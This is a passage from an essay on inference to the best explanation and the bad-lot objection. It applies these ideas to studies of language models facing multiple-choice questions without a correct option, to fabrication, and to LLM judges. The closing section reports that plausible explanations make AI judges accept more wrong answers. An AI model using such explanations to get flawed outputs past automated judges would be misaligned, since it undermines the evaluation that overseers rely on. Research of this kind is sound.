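Hₙ₊₁ = not H₁ and not H₂ and … and not Hₙ

Philosophers call this the catch-all hypothesis. One member of the enlarged set must be true, so the lot can no longer be bad.

The catch-all explains nothing, so a ranking by explanatory merit will put it last or leave it out. Physicists once had to choose between special relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the ether, which make the same predictions. If we add "neither theory is true" as a third candidate, we cannot say what it predicts, let alone how well it explains anything.

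In the plumber's case, the catch-all has a probability of 0.6, nearly twice that of the corroded joint. It is the most likely hypothesis and the least lovely. Bayes' rule can handle this if somebody supplies the number, but a rule that uses loveliness as a guide to likeliness will not select the catch-all even when it is probably true.

Lipton tried a version with only two candidates, a hypothesis and its negation. Dellsén's *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* applies this to a house with a broken lock, overturned furniture and missing valuables. A burglary would explain all of it, while "there was no burglary" explains none of it. The burglary is therefore the better explanation of the two, but any other story that accounted for the scene would also be better than its negation, because that negation would explain nothing either.

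Lipton also proposed an indirect comparison. If another suspect fits the evidence better than the butler does, then "the butler is innocent" also beats "the butler did it". Dellsén points out that this method only counts against hypotheses that lose to a rival. The real murderer may still not be on the detective's list. Suppose the favoured hypothesis is that there was a burglary. To defend it in the same way, one would have to show that a more detailed version, such as a burglary at three in the morning, beats "there was no burglary". But if the plain version cannot be compared with its negation, adding a time of day will not make the comparison possible.

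### Good reasoning from bad candidates

Lipton's other defence was that van Fraassen's position undermines itself. Van Fraassen grants that scientists are good at ranking theories. Lipton argued that they could not be if their background theories were mostly false. Those background theories were themselves chosen in earlier rankings, so true theories must have been among the candidates quite often. Dellsén answers that being "good at ranking" can mean ranking theories by the evidence or putting the truer theory first. Scientists may well be good at ranking by the evidence, but evidence can mislead, so their background theories could still be false. Nobody is reliably good at putting the truer theory first. For decades, geologists had better evidence for fixed continents than for continental drift.

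Jonah Schupbach, a more recent defender of IBE, called the objection misguided. No form of inference can guarantee the quality of its inputs, and even a valid deduction can lead from false premises to a false conclusion. He considers it unfair to blame IBE for a poor set of candidates.

Dellsén replies that the candidate explanations are not premises of the inference. Suppose you hear scratching in the wall and the patter of little feet, and your cheese disappears. You think of three explanations: an elaborate prank, a hallucination combined with memory loss, and cheese that has come to life. The premises are that these things happened and that the prank explains them best of the three. Both premises are true, but the conclusion, that somebody is playing a prank, is very improbable, because there is almost certainly a mouse. A valid deduction never leads from true premises to an improbable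 conclusion. Schupbach also can't simply assume that one of the candidates is true, because the same assumption would justify trusting the latest claim of a source whose earlier claims have all turned out to be false.

Dellsén has the stronger argument, although Schupbach is right that comparing candidate explanations and finding them are separate abilities. A reasoner who is excellent at comparing explanations can still go wrong by failing to find the right one.

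Davey's own rule combines the two. It allows belief in a hypothesis only if one has good reason to think that it is the best of all easily available explanations, and that it would remain the best if inquiry freely continued. The angry tenant fails the first condition, since the other flatmate's guilt was an easily available explanation. Davey calls this an easy bad lot. In a hard bad lot, the reasoner has considered every easily available explanation and is still not justified in thinking that one of them is true. For example, if someone carefully searches a large forest for Bigfoot and finds nothing, the best explanation is that there is no Bigfoot. But if the searcher knows very little about the forest and keeps finding surprising animals, that explanation may not remain the best as the search continues.

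No bad lot defeats the rule, but Davey admits that evidence strong enough to show that a hypothesis will stay ahead of all future rivals may also be strong enough to justify believing it directly, without IBE. Even so, the rule shows that the plumber lacked a reason to think the list of causes was reasonably complete.

### Taking away the right answer

MMLU is a widely used benchmark of 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, replaced the correct option with "None of the above" and gave the questions to 28 language models. They left out questions where the change would make another option defensible. If they removed "a fetus" from a question about the stages of development, for instance, "an embryo" would begin to look acceptable.

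Accuracy typically fell by a reported 30% to 50% when "None of the above" replaced the correct option. A small model, Llama 3 8B, fell from 63.2% to 28.5%, hardly better than the 25% expected from random guessing. The much larger DeepSeek-V3 fell from 90.8% to 65.7%. Scores stayed close to normal when "None of the above" replaced a wrong option instead, so the phrase itself did not cause the drop.

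People have the same difficulty. Tam and colleagues cite a study of students whose average score fell from 61% to 42% when "None of the above" was correct. Both students and models may assume that an examination contains the right answer, which is usually true. Only 352 of the original MMLU questions, or 2.5%, offered "None of the above". In the plumber's terms, anyone used to such tests will take P(S) to be nearly 1.

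Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, tested how much of the problem disappears when the instructions contradict this assumption. They took ten-option mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro and deleted the correct option from each. A model could choose one of the remaining nine or answer "ABSTAIN". Under the instructions, a correct answer earned four points, a wrong answer lost one and abstaining earned none. The main version of the instructions also told the model to abstain if no choice was correct.

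Deleting the correct option does not always leave a question without a correct answer. One question asked for the ratio of 15 toucans to 60 parrots, and after 1:4 was removed, the list still contained the equivalent 15:60. Kim and Jung therefore dropped 119 doubtful questions and kept 1,118. They asked each model every question three times and reported separately on questions that the model had answered correctly every time when the correct option was present. Lack of knowledge is a poor explanation for wrong choices on those questions once the correct option is removed.

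| Model | Correct, right option present | Chose a wrong option after its removal | The same, on questions always answered correctly before |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 11.6% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.5% | 14.4% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 94.1% | 18.9% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.3% | 31.0% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1% | 52.2% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2% | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 96.5% | 16.2% | 13.6% |
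| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 20.7% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.4% | 11.0% | 8.6% |

The figures for Qwen3-8B are less reliable than the rest because only about 77% of its responses after the removal were usable.

The wording of the instructions made a large difference. When they gave only the scoring rule, Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option on 31.2% of the questions that it had always answered correctly. Adding "If you are unsure, answer ABSTAIN" did not help (32.5%), but adding the statement that possibly none of the choices was correct lowered the rate to 9.1%. The same statement roughly halved the rate for GPT-5-mini. Much of the failure therefore comes from assuming that the list contains the answer. The remaining errors have some other cause, since the models had been told that the answer might be missing.

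Changing the penalty had almost no effect. Under this scoring rule, guessing raises the expected score if the chance of being right is above 20%. The threshold is 11% with a penalty of half a point and 33% with a penalty of two points. GPT-5-mini chose wrong options at rates of 13.1%, 12.8% and 13.2% as the penalty rose. Either the models did not take the penalty into account, or their confidence in their wrong choices exceeded all three thresholds.

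Experiments with video suggest that models are overconfident. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) reports that six video question-answering models gave their chosen option almost the same probability whether or not the right answer was listed. They gave "None of the above" a probability close to zero. These are probabilities the models assigned to text, not confidence levels they stated.

### When the model knows the answer

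Mathematics is an easy subject for this kind of test because a model can work out the answer and then look for it in the list. Tam and colleagues found that scores fell much less in mathematics than in subjects such as business ethics, where a model has to weigh the options against each other. Kim and Jung also tried 340 questions from many subjects, and GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option 46.5% of the time.

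But models that work out the right answer do not always choose the correct option. In *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways…*, Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) gave models 300 arithmetic problems in which the last option, "Something else", was always correct. GPT-3.5 reasoned correctly in 80% of them but chose "Something else" in only 16.7%. Models that made this mistake often recalculated until they arrived at one of the listed numbers.

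This is an easy bad lot in Davey's sense, but a strange one, because GPT-3.5 had already written down the correct answer and gave it up when it was not on the list. The angry tenant never thought of the other flatmate at all. A poor set of candidates therefore cannot fully explain GPT-3.5's error. The model must also have treated the list as more reliable than its own calculation.

A model can also choose "Something else" without knowing the answer. GPT-4o chose it in 97.7% of the arithmetic problems but reasoned correctly in 92.7%, since a wrong result will usually be missing from the list too. In a set of logic puzzles, it chose "Something else" 84% of the time and reasoned correctly 42% of the time. These tests can therefore overstate how well a model recognizes a bad lot.

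### The nearest wrong answer

Models do not pick among wrong options at random. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026), which covers models that answer questions about images, reports that performance collapsed when the right option was missing, except on an easy set of questions about dogs. The wrong options in that set came from unrelated subjects, and both models rejected the whole list almost every time. A bad lot is evidently much easier to recognize when none of its options is plausible.

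Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) can say more exactly what makes a wrong option attractive, because the options in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* differ in a known way. One of their problems is to pair up two groups, such as students and tutors, who have ranked each other, possibly with ties. A pairing is weakly stable if no student and tutor would both strictly prefer each other to their present partners. It is super-stable if no student and tutor who aren't paired together both like each other at least as much as their present partners. Strong stability lies in between. A weakly stable pairing always exists, but for some rankings there is no super-stable one.

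The researchers tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model OSS-120B. They gave each model four or five pairings that satisfied different requirements and asked for one that satisfied a particular requirement. Nearly all the wrong choices satisfied a weaker version of that requirement, such as strong stability instead of super-stability. No model chose "None of the above" when a valid pairing was present, and all of them chose it too rarely when there was none. GPT-5.2 was much better than the others at finding a valid pairing, but it did markedly worse when none was valid, especially in larger problems.

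In effect, the models followed Kuipers's rule and found the candidate closest to what the question asked for. Their mistake was to present it as the answer, which draws an absolute conclusion from a comparative premise, the step Kuipers wanted to avoid. Loveliness has no obvious part in this, because a weakly stable pairing resembles the right answer more than the other pairings do but does not explain anything better.

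### Newer models and special training

Newer models generally do better, though not always. In Kim and Jung's test, GPT-5-mini chose wrong options less than half as often as GPT-4.1-mini, and the gap between the two nano models was even wider. But Claude Sonnet 5 chose wrong options slightly more often than GPT-5-nano, although it had scored slightly higher when the right option was present. Accuracy with the right option present is therefore a poor guide to behaviour without it. None of these experiments included the strongest models available at the end of 2026, and GPT-5 ran at a low reasoning setting, so the best current systems may do better than the table suggests.

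Reasoning before answering seems to help. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the right answer with "None of the other answers" in 68 medical questions, and a clinician checked each one. Accuracy fell by 9 percentage points for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and 16 for o3-mini, also a reasoning model. It fell by 26 to 38 points for the four other models, including Llama 3.3 70B, which dropped from 81% to 43%. With so few questions the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference between the two groups is large.

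Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on pairs of right and wrong answers to questions that included "None of the above" as an option. Its accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when that option was correct, but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when the option was offered but wrong. The model had partly learned when to choose the option and partly learned just to choose it more often.

### When there is no list

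People who use a chatbot seldom supply a list of options, so the candidates are whatever the model can generate. Floridi and colleagues describe the process as exploring a space of possible continuations, guided by learned probabilities. In practice, the candidates are the answers that the model has a reasonable chance of producing. These may well be a bad lot, even though a language model gives every string of words some probability, however small, and so the full space always contains the truth.

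The analogy with the examination is closest when a question has no valid answer. Hosseini and colleagues also asked models to construct a super-stable pairing without a list of options, and in half of the cases none existed. GPT-5.2 was good at recognizing these cases with groups of ten, but did no better than the other models with groups of thirty. When the instructions explicitly allowed the answer that no solution exists, the models recognized more of the impossible cases but also gave that answer to many problems that did have a solution. They had chosen "None of the above" too rarely when given a list, so a model's level of caution seems to vary with the kind of task.

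The analogy is weaker for ordinary questions of fact. The examination mostly creates easy bad lots, where the model can produce the right answer and only has to trust it over the listed options. A model asked about something it never learned has no better answer available. A question about someone's birthday is not a bad-lot case, because the model can write all 365 dates and lacks only the evidence to choose among them. The bad-lot objection therefore explains only some fabrications.

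Models may neglect "None of the above" at least partly because it is rarely the correct answer in ordinary tests. This is a simpler explanation than the reason philosophers rank the catch-all last, which is that it explains nothing. The experiments don't support applying that reason to models, since the wrong options in an arithmetic test explain nothing either, and models still choose them.

### Asking the same model again

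If none of a model's possible answers is true, asking it the same question repeatedly, as Kalai and colleagues did, won't produce a true one. Suppose it gives three answers with text probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%, and all three are false. In twenty attempts, the first answer will appear about sixteen times and win any vote. The count would be the same if the first answer were true. Like the plumber's comparison, resampling compares the candidates only with one another, so P(S) remains unknown.

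More attempts would not help much. If the true answer has a text probability of one in 1,000, fifteen attempts will miss it 98.5% of the time. If it turns up once, the other fourteen answers will outvote it. Asking the model to pick the best of its answers fails for the same reason, unless its review adds something new, such as a calculation or a source.

Disagreement between answers is still a useful warning, but agreement is weak evidence of truth. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that a model repeats with the same meaning in all fifteen further attempts. Among nine models of different sizes, the larger ones made far fewer inconsistent errors, but consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly.

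They then tested a method that measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning. Its score is the chance that it rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The method scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on consistent ones. Asking the model directly whether its answer was true did somewhat better on consistent errors, scoring between 0.53 and 0.75.

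Using a different model helped more. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error. Tan and colleagues fed one model's answers into another and trained a detector on both models' internal activity, which improved detection in all the models they tested. The second model helps because it has learned different things and so makes different mistakes. But Tan and colleagues suspect that some consistent errors come from popular misconceptions in the training text, and two models that learned the same misconception may both be wrong.

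## One disease or two, and whether better explanations are truer

A multiple-choice exam that omits the correct answer tests whether a reasoner notices the omission. Reasoners can also go wrong when the correct explanation is listed, along with all the figures needed to identify it, because they find another explanation more attractive. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo studied this mistake using imaginary patients. Her results bear on the older philosophical question of whether virtues such as simplicity are signs that an explanation is true or only make it pleasing.

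### Lombrozo's aliens

Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked students to act as doctors on the planet Zorg. An alien called Treda has sore minttels and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms. Morad's disease always causes only the soreness, and a Humel infection always causes only the spots. Nothing else causes either symptom. When the students were not told how common the diseases were, 96% found Tritchet's syndrome alone the most satisfying explanation.

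That may have been sensible, since having one disease is usually more probable than having two. So in a second experiment, Lombrozo told 144 students how many aliens had each disease. Each student saw one of eight sets of numbers, and in six of them having the two diseases was more probable than having the one. Students had to multiply two proportions to see this. The table shows five of the eight groups, with 18 students in each.

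| Aliens with the single disease | Aliens expected to have both of the others | Single disease as a share of the two numbers | Students who chose the single disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 94% | 94% |
| 50 | 56 | 47% | 89% |
| 50 | 73 | 41% | 61% |
| 50 | 100 | 33% | 67% |
| 50 | 504 | 9% | 39% |

Someone who always picked the more probable explanation would never have chosen the single disease in the last four rows. The students did respond to the numbers, but more than a third still preferred the single disease when it was ten times less probable.

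Lombrozo measured the bias by treating the share of students who chose an explanation as a probability. By this measure, the students behaved as though the simpler explanation had started out about four times as probable as the complex one, and then gave the numbers roughly their proper weight. In the fourth row, for example, the odds were two to one against the single disease. Multiplying the single disease's odds by four makes them two to one in its favour, or 67%, the share of students who chose it. The factor describes the group and does not show that any particular student overrated the simpler explanation by exactly that much.

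Poor arithmetic doesn't seem to be the reason. When Lombrozo gave the same students a problem that required this kind of multiplication, 69% solved it, and those who did were hardly more likely than the others to have chosen the combination.

In a third experiment, 108 participants watched aliens being tested one after another and later estimated how common each disease was. The single disease affected about 7% of the aliens. When the combination was twice as probable, participants who had chosen the single disease estimated its frequency at 19% on average, while those who had chosen the combination estimated 8%. When the combination was ten times as probable, the estimates were 29% and 10%, although that difference alone could be due to chance. The estimates for the other two diseases showed no such pattern. Lombrozo concluded that committing to the simple explanation had distorted people's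 sense of the evidence. If poor estimates had instead led people to choose the single disease, they should also have appeared in the groups where that disease was probable, but they did not.

The bias largely disappeared when Lombrozo did the multiplication for the students. Only 17% chose the single disease when told that 50 aliens had it and about 73 had both of the others, compared with 61% of those who had to work out the second number. When Lombrozo asked for the "most likely" explanation without giving that number, 46% still chose the single disease. People seem to use simplicity mainly as a substitute for a probability they don't have.

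### How probable are two diseases?

The substitute works well in some conditions and badly in others. Suppose that one disease affects 2% of people and two others affect 20% each. The diseases occur independently and always cause their symptoms. The probability of having both of the common diseases is then

0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

which is twice the 0.02 for the single disease. In a population of 10,000, 200 people have the single disease and 400 have the pair. Eight of them have all three, so 592 people have both symptoms. Of these, 34% have the single disease and 68% have the pair. These are the same odds as in the fourth row of the table.

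The result is very different if the three diseases are equally common. If each affects a share p of the population, the pair affects p², so the single disease is 1/p times as probable as the pair. For diseases that affect one person in a hundred, it is 100 times as probable. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) suggest that people may prefer one disease to two because they assume that diseases are rare.

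The calculation also assumes that the two common diseases are independent. If half of the people with one also catch the other, the pair has a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, five times that of the single disease. The calculation assumes, too, that both explanations account for the symptoms equally well. In *Simplicity and complexity preferences in causal explanation*, Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019) point out that simple explanations generally have higher prior probabilities but often fit the data less well. For example, a disease that affects 4% of people but causes both symptoms in only a quarter of them accounts for the symptoms in 1% of the population. A pair of diseases that affects 2% of people and always causes both symptoms accounts for them in twice as many.

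How we count causes also matters. *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* describes the usual measure of simplicity as the number of causes an explanation cites. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* counts only the causes the explanation leaves unexplained, which makes better sense in terms of probability. If depression always led to insomnia and insomnia always led to fatigue, then "depression and insomnia" would be exactly as probable as "depression", although it cites one more cause. The second paper, which studied 544 adults, found a strong preference for one cause over two when there were two independent effects to explain. The preference was modest when two causes jointly produced a single effect, and in a third arrangement people preferred the more complex explanation.

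### Voltaire's objection

Even if people prefer lovely explanations, they may have no reason to expect the world to be lovely. Lipton called this Voltaire's objection. In *Candide*, Voltaire mocked a philosopher who maintains through every disaster that this is the best of all possible worlds, and a person who infers the loveliest explanation may seem to assume that this is the loveliest. *Explanatory Reasoning & Informativeness* (McCain and Poston, 2024) describes the objection as a challenge to defenders of IBE to give grounds for thinking that better explanations are more likely to be true.

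Isaac Newton's claim that "nature is pleased with simplicity" and does without superfluous causes restates the assumption that Voltaire disputed, so it doesn't answer his objection. It is more useful to ask when each explanatory virtue raises the probability of a hypothesis. In the disease example, whether simplicity does so depends on facts about diseases, not on the character of nature as a whole.

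Another argument for simplicity comes from statistics. Most data contain accidental variation. A complicated hypothesis can fit this variation along with the underlying pattern, so it may match the existing data closely and still predict new data badly. For example, a curve that bends to pass through every point on a graph often misses the next one. Statisticians therefore have several formal methods for penalizing complexity. The argument is strongest when data are few and noisy, and it weakens as data accumulate.

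Scope raises the probability of a hypothesis when the additional facts it covers are ones that its rivals make less probable. McCain and Poston give an example with two explanations, which start with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. There are two facts to explain. The first explanation gives each of them a probability of 0.9, and the second gives each 0.3. By Bayes' rule, observing both facts raises the probability of the first explanation from 0.3 to

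(0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 0.79

After only one of the facts, the probability would be 0.56. The second fact raises it further only because it is independent of the first under each explanation. If the second fact merely restated the first, the probability would stay at 0.56. An explanation also gains no probability from accounting for a fact that every rival accounts for equally well.

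Unification can make a coincidence unsurprising. Suppose that two colleagues each have a one in 100 chance of a stomach upset on any given evening, and both fall ill on the same evening. If their illnesses are unrelated, the chance of this is one in 10,000. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the canteen served them both spoiled food, the shared cause is ten times as probable as the coincidence. But the shared cause has to be more probable than the coincidence. A secret poisoner would unify the two illnesses just as well, but if the chance of a poisoner is one in a million, coincidence is a hundred times as probable. The conspiracy theories Lipton discusses often fail in this way, because the plan that connects the events requires many people to cooperate and keep quiet.

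Fit with background knowledge is the virtue most directly connected with probability. If a hypothesis contradicts something that is 99.9% certain, its probability cannot exceed 0.1%. But the background knowledge may be wrong. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus did not follow the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier kept the theory and proposed an unknown planet, and astronomers soon discovered Neptune. Leverrier later explained an irregularity in Mercury's orbit in the same way, with a planet he called Vulcan. Vulcan does not exist, and the irregularity turned out to be evidence against Newton's theory.

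### Can a more informative theory be more probable?

Van Fraassen has another argument against the explanatory virtues, which, unlike his bad-lot objection, does not depend on missing candidates. He holds that better explanations are more informative, and that a more informative theory can be false in more ways. A theory that contains everything in another and adds something cannot be more probable than the other. Informativeness is therefore no reason to believe a theory, although he allows that it may be a reason to accept one as a working hypothesis.

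The logical point is correct, because "Treda has Tritchet's syndrome and a Humel infection" cannot be more probable than "Treda has Tritchet's syndrome". The point also applies to fabricated answers, in which much of the detail explains nothing. "Mark Bils was born on 22 March 1958" is less probable than "Mark Bils was born in 1958", even if the full date looks more as though someone looked it up.

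McCain and Poston reply that most rival explanations are not related in this way. Newton's laws replaced Kepler's account of how planets speed up near the sun with a more general one, rather than adding a claim to it. Tritchet's syndrome and the combination of Morad's disease with a Humel infection are also explanations that don't contain each other, so van Fraassen's rule leaves open which is more probable.

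They also argue that the rule would forbid far more than IBE. Suppose your pizza has disappeared from the refrigerator and you conclude that your roommate ate it. Adding this belief makes it less likely that all your beliefs are true. But so does adding any other uncertain belief, including the belief that a card drawn at random will not be the king of hearts. If lowering the probability of the whole set were a reason not to believe something, we could hardly learn anything.

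A third part of their reply distinguishes the balance of evidence, which is how probable it makes a claim, from its weight, which is how much evidence there is. You might give a new die a 5/6 chance of not landing on one, and still say 5/6 after a million rolls, but you would then have much more evidence for that answer. Similarly, learning how smoking causes cancer may hardly change the probability that it does, if the statistics were already overwhelming. But knowing the mechanism would still support the conclusion if part of the statistics turned out to be fabricated.

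These replies defeat the general argument, but they don't show that lovely explanations tend to be true. Weight makes a probability more secure without making it higher. In the example with 0.3 and 0.79, the rise comes entirely from how probable each explanation makes the facts. Whether being a good explanation adds anything beyond that is a separate dispute. The example also assumes that only two explanations are possible, which a real reasoner usually cannot do.

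### The record of science

Another way to answer Voltaire's objection is to point to the success of science. Richard Boyd developed the best-known version of this argument in the 1980s. Scientists rely on accepted theories when they design experiments and choose between hypotheses, and their methods have produced increasingly accurate theories. Boyd argued that the best explanation for this is that the accepted theories are at least approximately true. Since scientists mostly arrived at those theories by IBE, he concluded that IBE must be reliable.

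Critics such as Larry Laudan and Arthur Fine objected that Boyd uses an inference to the best explanation to defend inference to the best explanation. Stathis Psillos defends Boyd by distinguishing two kinds of circularity. An argument that includes its conclusion among its premises is always worthless, but Boyd's argument only uses the rule it defends, and using the rule does not guarantee that the argument will support it.

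The Stanford Encyclopedia tests this defence with an imaginary community that always infers the worst explanation. The community's theories fail constantly. The worst explanation of these failures is that its rule is reliable, so that is what the community infers. Psillos can exclude this case because he also requires that there be no reason to doubt the rule. But IBE has sometimes led scientists to false theories too, and it is unclear how many such failures would give us reason to doubt it.

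Some philosophers avoid the circularity by counting successes. They argue that each confirmed case, such as Neptune, supports the reliability of IBE, much as each black raven supports the claim that all ravens are black. This argument is fairer because it does not assume its conclusion, but the count must also include failures such as Vulcan. Even a complete record would give only an average success rate for scientists, who choose their hypotheses carefully and then test them, so we would learn little from it about explanations that nobody tests.

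The limited answers to Voltaire's objection therefore hold up best. A doctor can prefer one rare disease to two without believing that the world is lovely, as long as she knows that the diseases are about equally rare and that one does not make the other more likely.

### Explaining a claim makes it more believable

A person can also become more confident in a claim just by explaining it. Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed studies in which people became more confident that a possibility was true after they had to explain it or imagine that it had happened.

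Koehler argues that this happens because people who explain a hypothesis have to treat it as true for a while and see how well it accounts for the evidence. Meanwhile, they think about the problem in terms of the hypothesis, judge the evidence in light of it and look for information that bears on it. They give the alternatives less attention, so their confidence shifts from the alternatives to the hypothesis. Lombrozo's third experiment may show a related effect, since participants who chose the simple explanation then remembered its cause as more common than it was.

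This increase in confidence is not evidence. If one group explained why a company will succeed and another explained why it will fail, both could become more confident, and at least one would be wrong.

### Do language models prefer simple explanations?

Language models might have learned the human preference for simplicity from their training text. In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, Sun and Saparov (2025) tested whether models produce the simplest hypothesis that explains a set of facts. Occam's razor is the principle of preferring the simpler theory, other things being equal.

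The researchers generated small fictional worlds with invented kinds of things, so that models could not rely on memory. In one world, every sorple is a dropant and every dropant is a gomper. David and Brian are sorples, Angela is a gomper, and all three are rainy. The researchers wanted the answer "Every gomper is rainy", because this one rule covers all three cases. A model gave that rule but also added an unnecessary one, "Every dropant is rainy".

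Sun and Saparov scored each answer in three ways. An answer was weakly correct if it explained all the observations, and strongly correct if it matched the simplest set of hypotheses exactly. Its quality score was the average number of times each of its hypotheses was used in an explanation, divided by the same average for the simplest set. In one example, the simplest set had three hypotheses, each used three times. The answer being scored had five hypotheses used ten times in total, an average of two, so its score was 2/3. When people compared rival answers to 100 of these questions, their favourite had the best score 79% of the time.

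The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 and o3, on 100 problems in each condition. With a single missing hypothesis and only one level of categories, every model was more than 80% accurate. When several hypotheses were missing, adding a second level lowered most models' accuracy from above 80% to below 50%, although the average number of missing hypotheses rose only from 3.0 to 3.5. With four levels, all the models still explained every observation in at least 20% of the problems, but they rarely found the simplest explanation. Newer reasoning models did better, but they also explained the observations more often than they found a simple explanation. The models sometimes reversed a relation, as in "all mammals are cats", or repeated an observation as if it explained itself.

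Lombrozo's students made a different mistake. They were given both explanations and overrated the simple one, while the models had to find the simple one themselves and often did not. The two experiments therefore cannot show whether models have a weaker preference for simple explanations than people do or are just poor at searching for them.

The test also does not show whether simpler answers are truer. The simplest answer is correct in these worlds because Sun and Saparov built them that way, and their theoretical justification assumes that a theory with fewer rules is more probable. Van Fraassen's point applies here, because "every gomper is rainy" implies "every dropant is rainy" and so cannot be the more probable of the two. Adding the narrower rule to the general one was redundant, but it did not make the answer less likely to be true. The general rule can count as more probable only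 if we treat the two as competing accounts of how the facts arose and give the simpler one a higher prior.

Other work suggests that models may be better than people at one part of diagnosis. If a patient has two symptoms and a test confirms a disease that causes both, there is less reason to suspect other diseases. In the invented population above, the probability that a patient with both symptoms has the pair of common diseases falls from 68% to 4% once we know the patient has the single disease. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) reports that most models lowered their estimates a lot in such problems, while people lowered theirs only a little. Most models also treated independent causes as independent, which people often failed to do.

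Recognizing whether one statement explains another is harder for language models. *CLEAR-3K* (2025) reports that models often took one statement to explain another because the two had similar words or subjects. "Water freezes at 0°C" and "ice floats on water" are both true and closely related, but the first does not explain the second. Larger models identified more real explanations but were also more easily misled by this similarity. Models that make this mistake are responding to the similarity, which often accompanies a good explanation, rather than to how much the statement explains.

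### Scoring explanations automatically

If explanatory virtues are signs of truth, a program should be able to measure them and pick out the right answer. Dalal, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models*, built such a program and called it IBE-Eval. They used questions with two possible causes or effects of an everyday event. GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models wrote an explanation for each option as a chain of if-then steps, and IBE-Eval scored it by four criteria:

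- Consistency: whether a logic program could derive the conclusion from the explanation.
- Parsimony: how many steps the derivation needed, and how many new concepts the explanation brought in.
- Coherence: how strongly the first half of each step supported the second, according to another language model.
- Uncertainty: how much the explanation hedged, with words such as "probably" or "might".

A simple statistical model combined the scores and chose the option with the better explanation. It was right in 70% to 77% of cases, depending on the language model and the set of questions, compared with 50% for guessing. When GPT-3.5 judged the explanations directly, it was right in 43% to 63% of cases. Human judges were right in 90% or more, but they were the researchers.

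Consistency alone chose the right answer only 51% to 55% of the time, because the models wrote logically valid explanations for wrong answers as often as for right ones. Parsimony helped somewhat, because the models added assumptions to make the wrong answers follow. Explanations of wrong answers had on average 6% more steps and 10% more new concepts. Uncertainty was the best single predictor, since the models hedged more when explaining the wrong option.

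But hedging is not an explanatory virtue, because an explanation with "probably" in it explains as much as the same explanation without it. Part of IBE-Eval's success therefore came from a sign of the model's own confidence. Training on people's ratings might weaken that sign, since those ratings can reward confident answers. Dalal and colleagues also did not check whether the premises were true, and they observed that an explanation could be consistent but factually wrong. The models they used are now very old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems, but the distinction between a valid explanation and a true one still applies.

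### Explanations that mislead judges and readers

Later experiments have tested how explanations affect their readers. Developers often use one language model to judge another's answers, in training and in testing. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, gave 14 such judges a picture, a question about it and a proposed answer. The questions covered medical images, charts and pictures that tend to provoke fabrication. Of the 180 answers in the main test, 96 were wrong. The judges saw each answer alone and with various explanations written by GPT-5.4 mini.

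| What the judges saw | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| With a plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| With a deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

An ordinary explanation made the judges accept more wrong answers and more right ones. Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory to measure separately how well a judge tells right answers from wrong ones and how willing it is to accept answers in general. On average, the judges became clearly more willing to accept answers, but their ability to tell right ones from wrong ones did not clearly change. Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would hardly notice that the judges were missing many more errors.

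These averages also show how strongly a judge's acceptance indicates that an answer is right. Without an explanation, judges accepted 76.7% of right answers and 57.6% of wrong ones, so an acceptance multiplied the odds that an answer was right by 1.33. With step-by-step reasoning, they accepted 88.3% and 71.4%, and the factor fell to 1.24. The explanations made judges more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, and their acceptance, already weak evidence, became slightly weaker.

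The judges responded to specific, relevant support for the answer. Empty text in the form of an explanation made them slightly stricter, and reasoning copied from a different question made them much stricter. The researchers also tried 41 persuasion techniques, and those that raters found more rhetorical were no more effective. Responding to specific, relevant support is desirable if that support is true, and in this experiment the judges could have checked it against the picture.

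Some judges were easier to mislead than others. When the open models saw an explanation, the share of wrong answers they rejected fell by about 20 percentage points. For four of the six commercial models, it fell by 4 to 13 points. The other two rejected more wrong answers, with increases of 2 to 6 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6 to 11 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, although Luna became more lenient on a separate set of questions. Warning the judges or having them solve the problem first helped only some of them.

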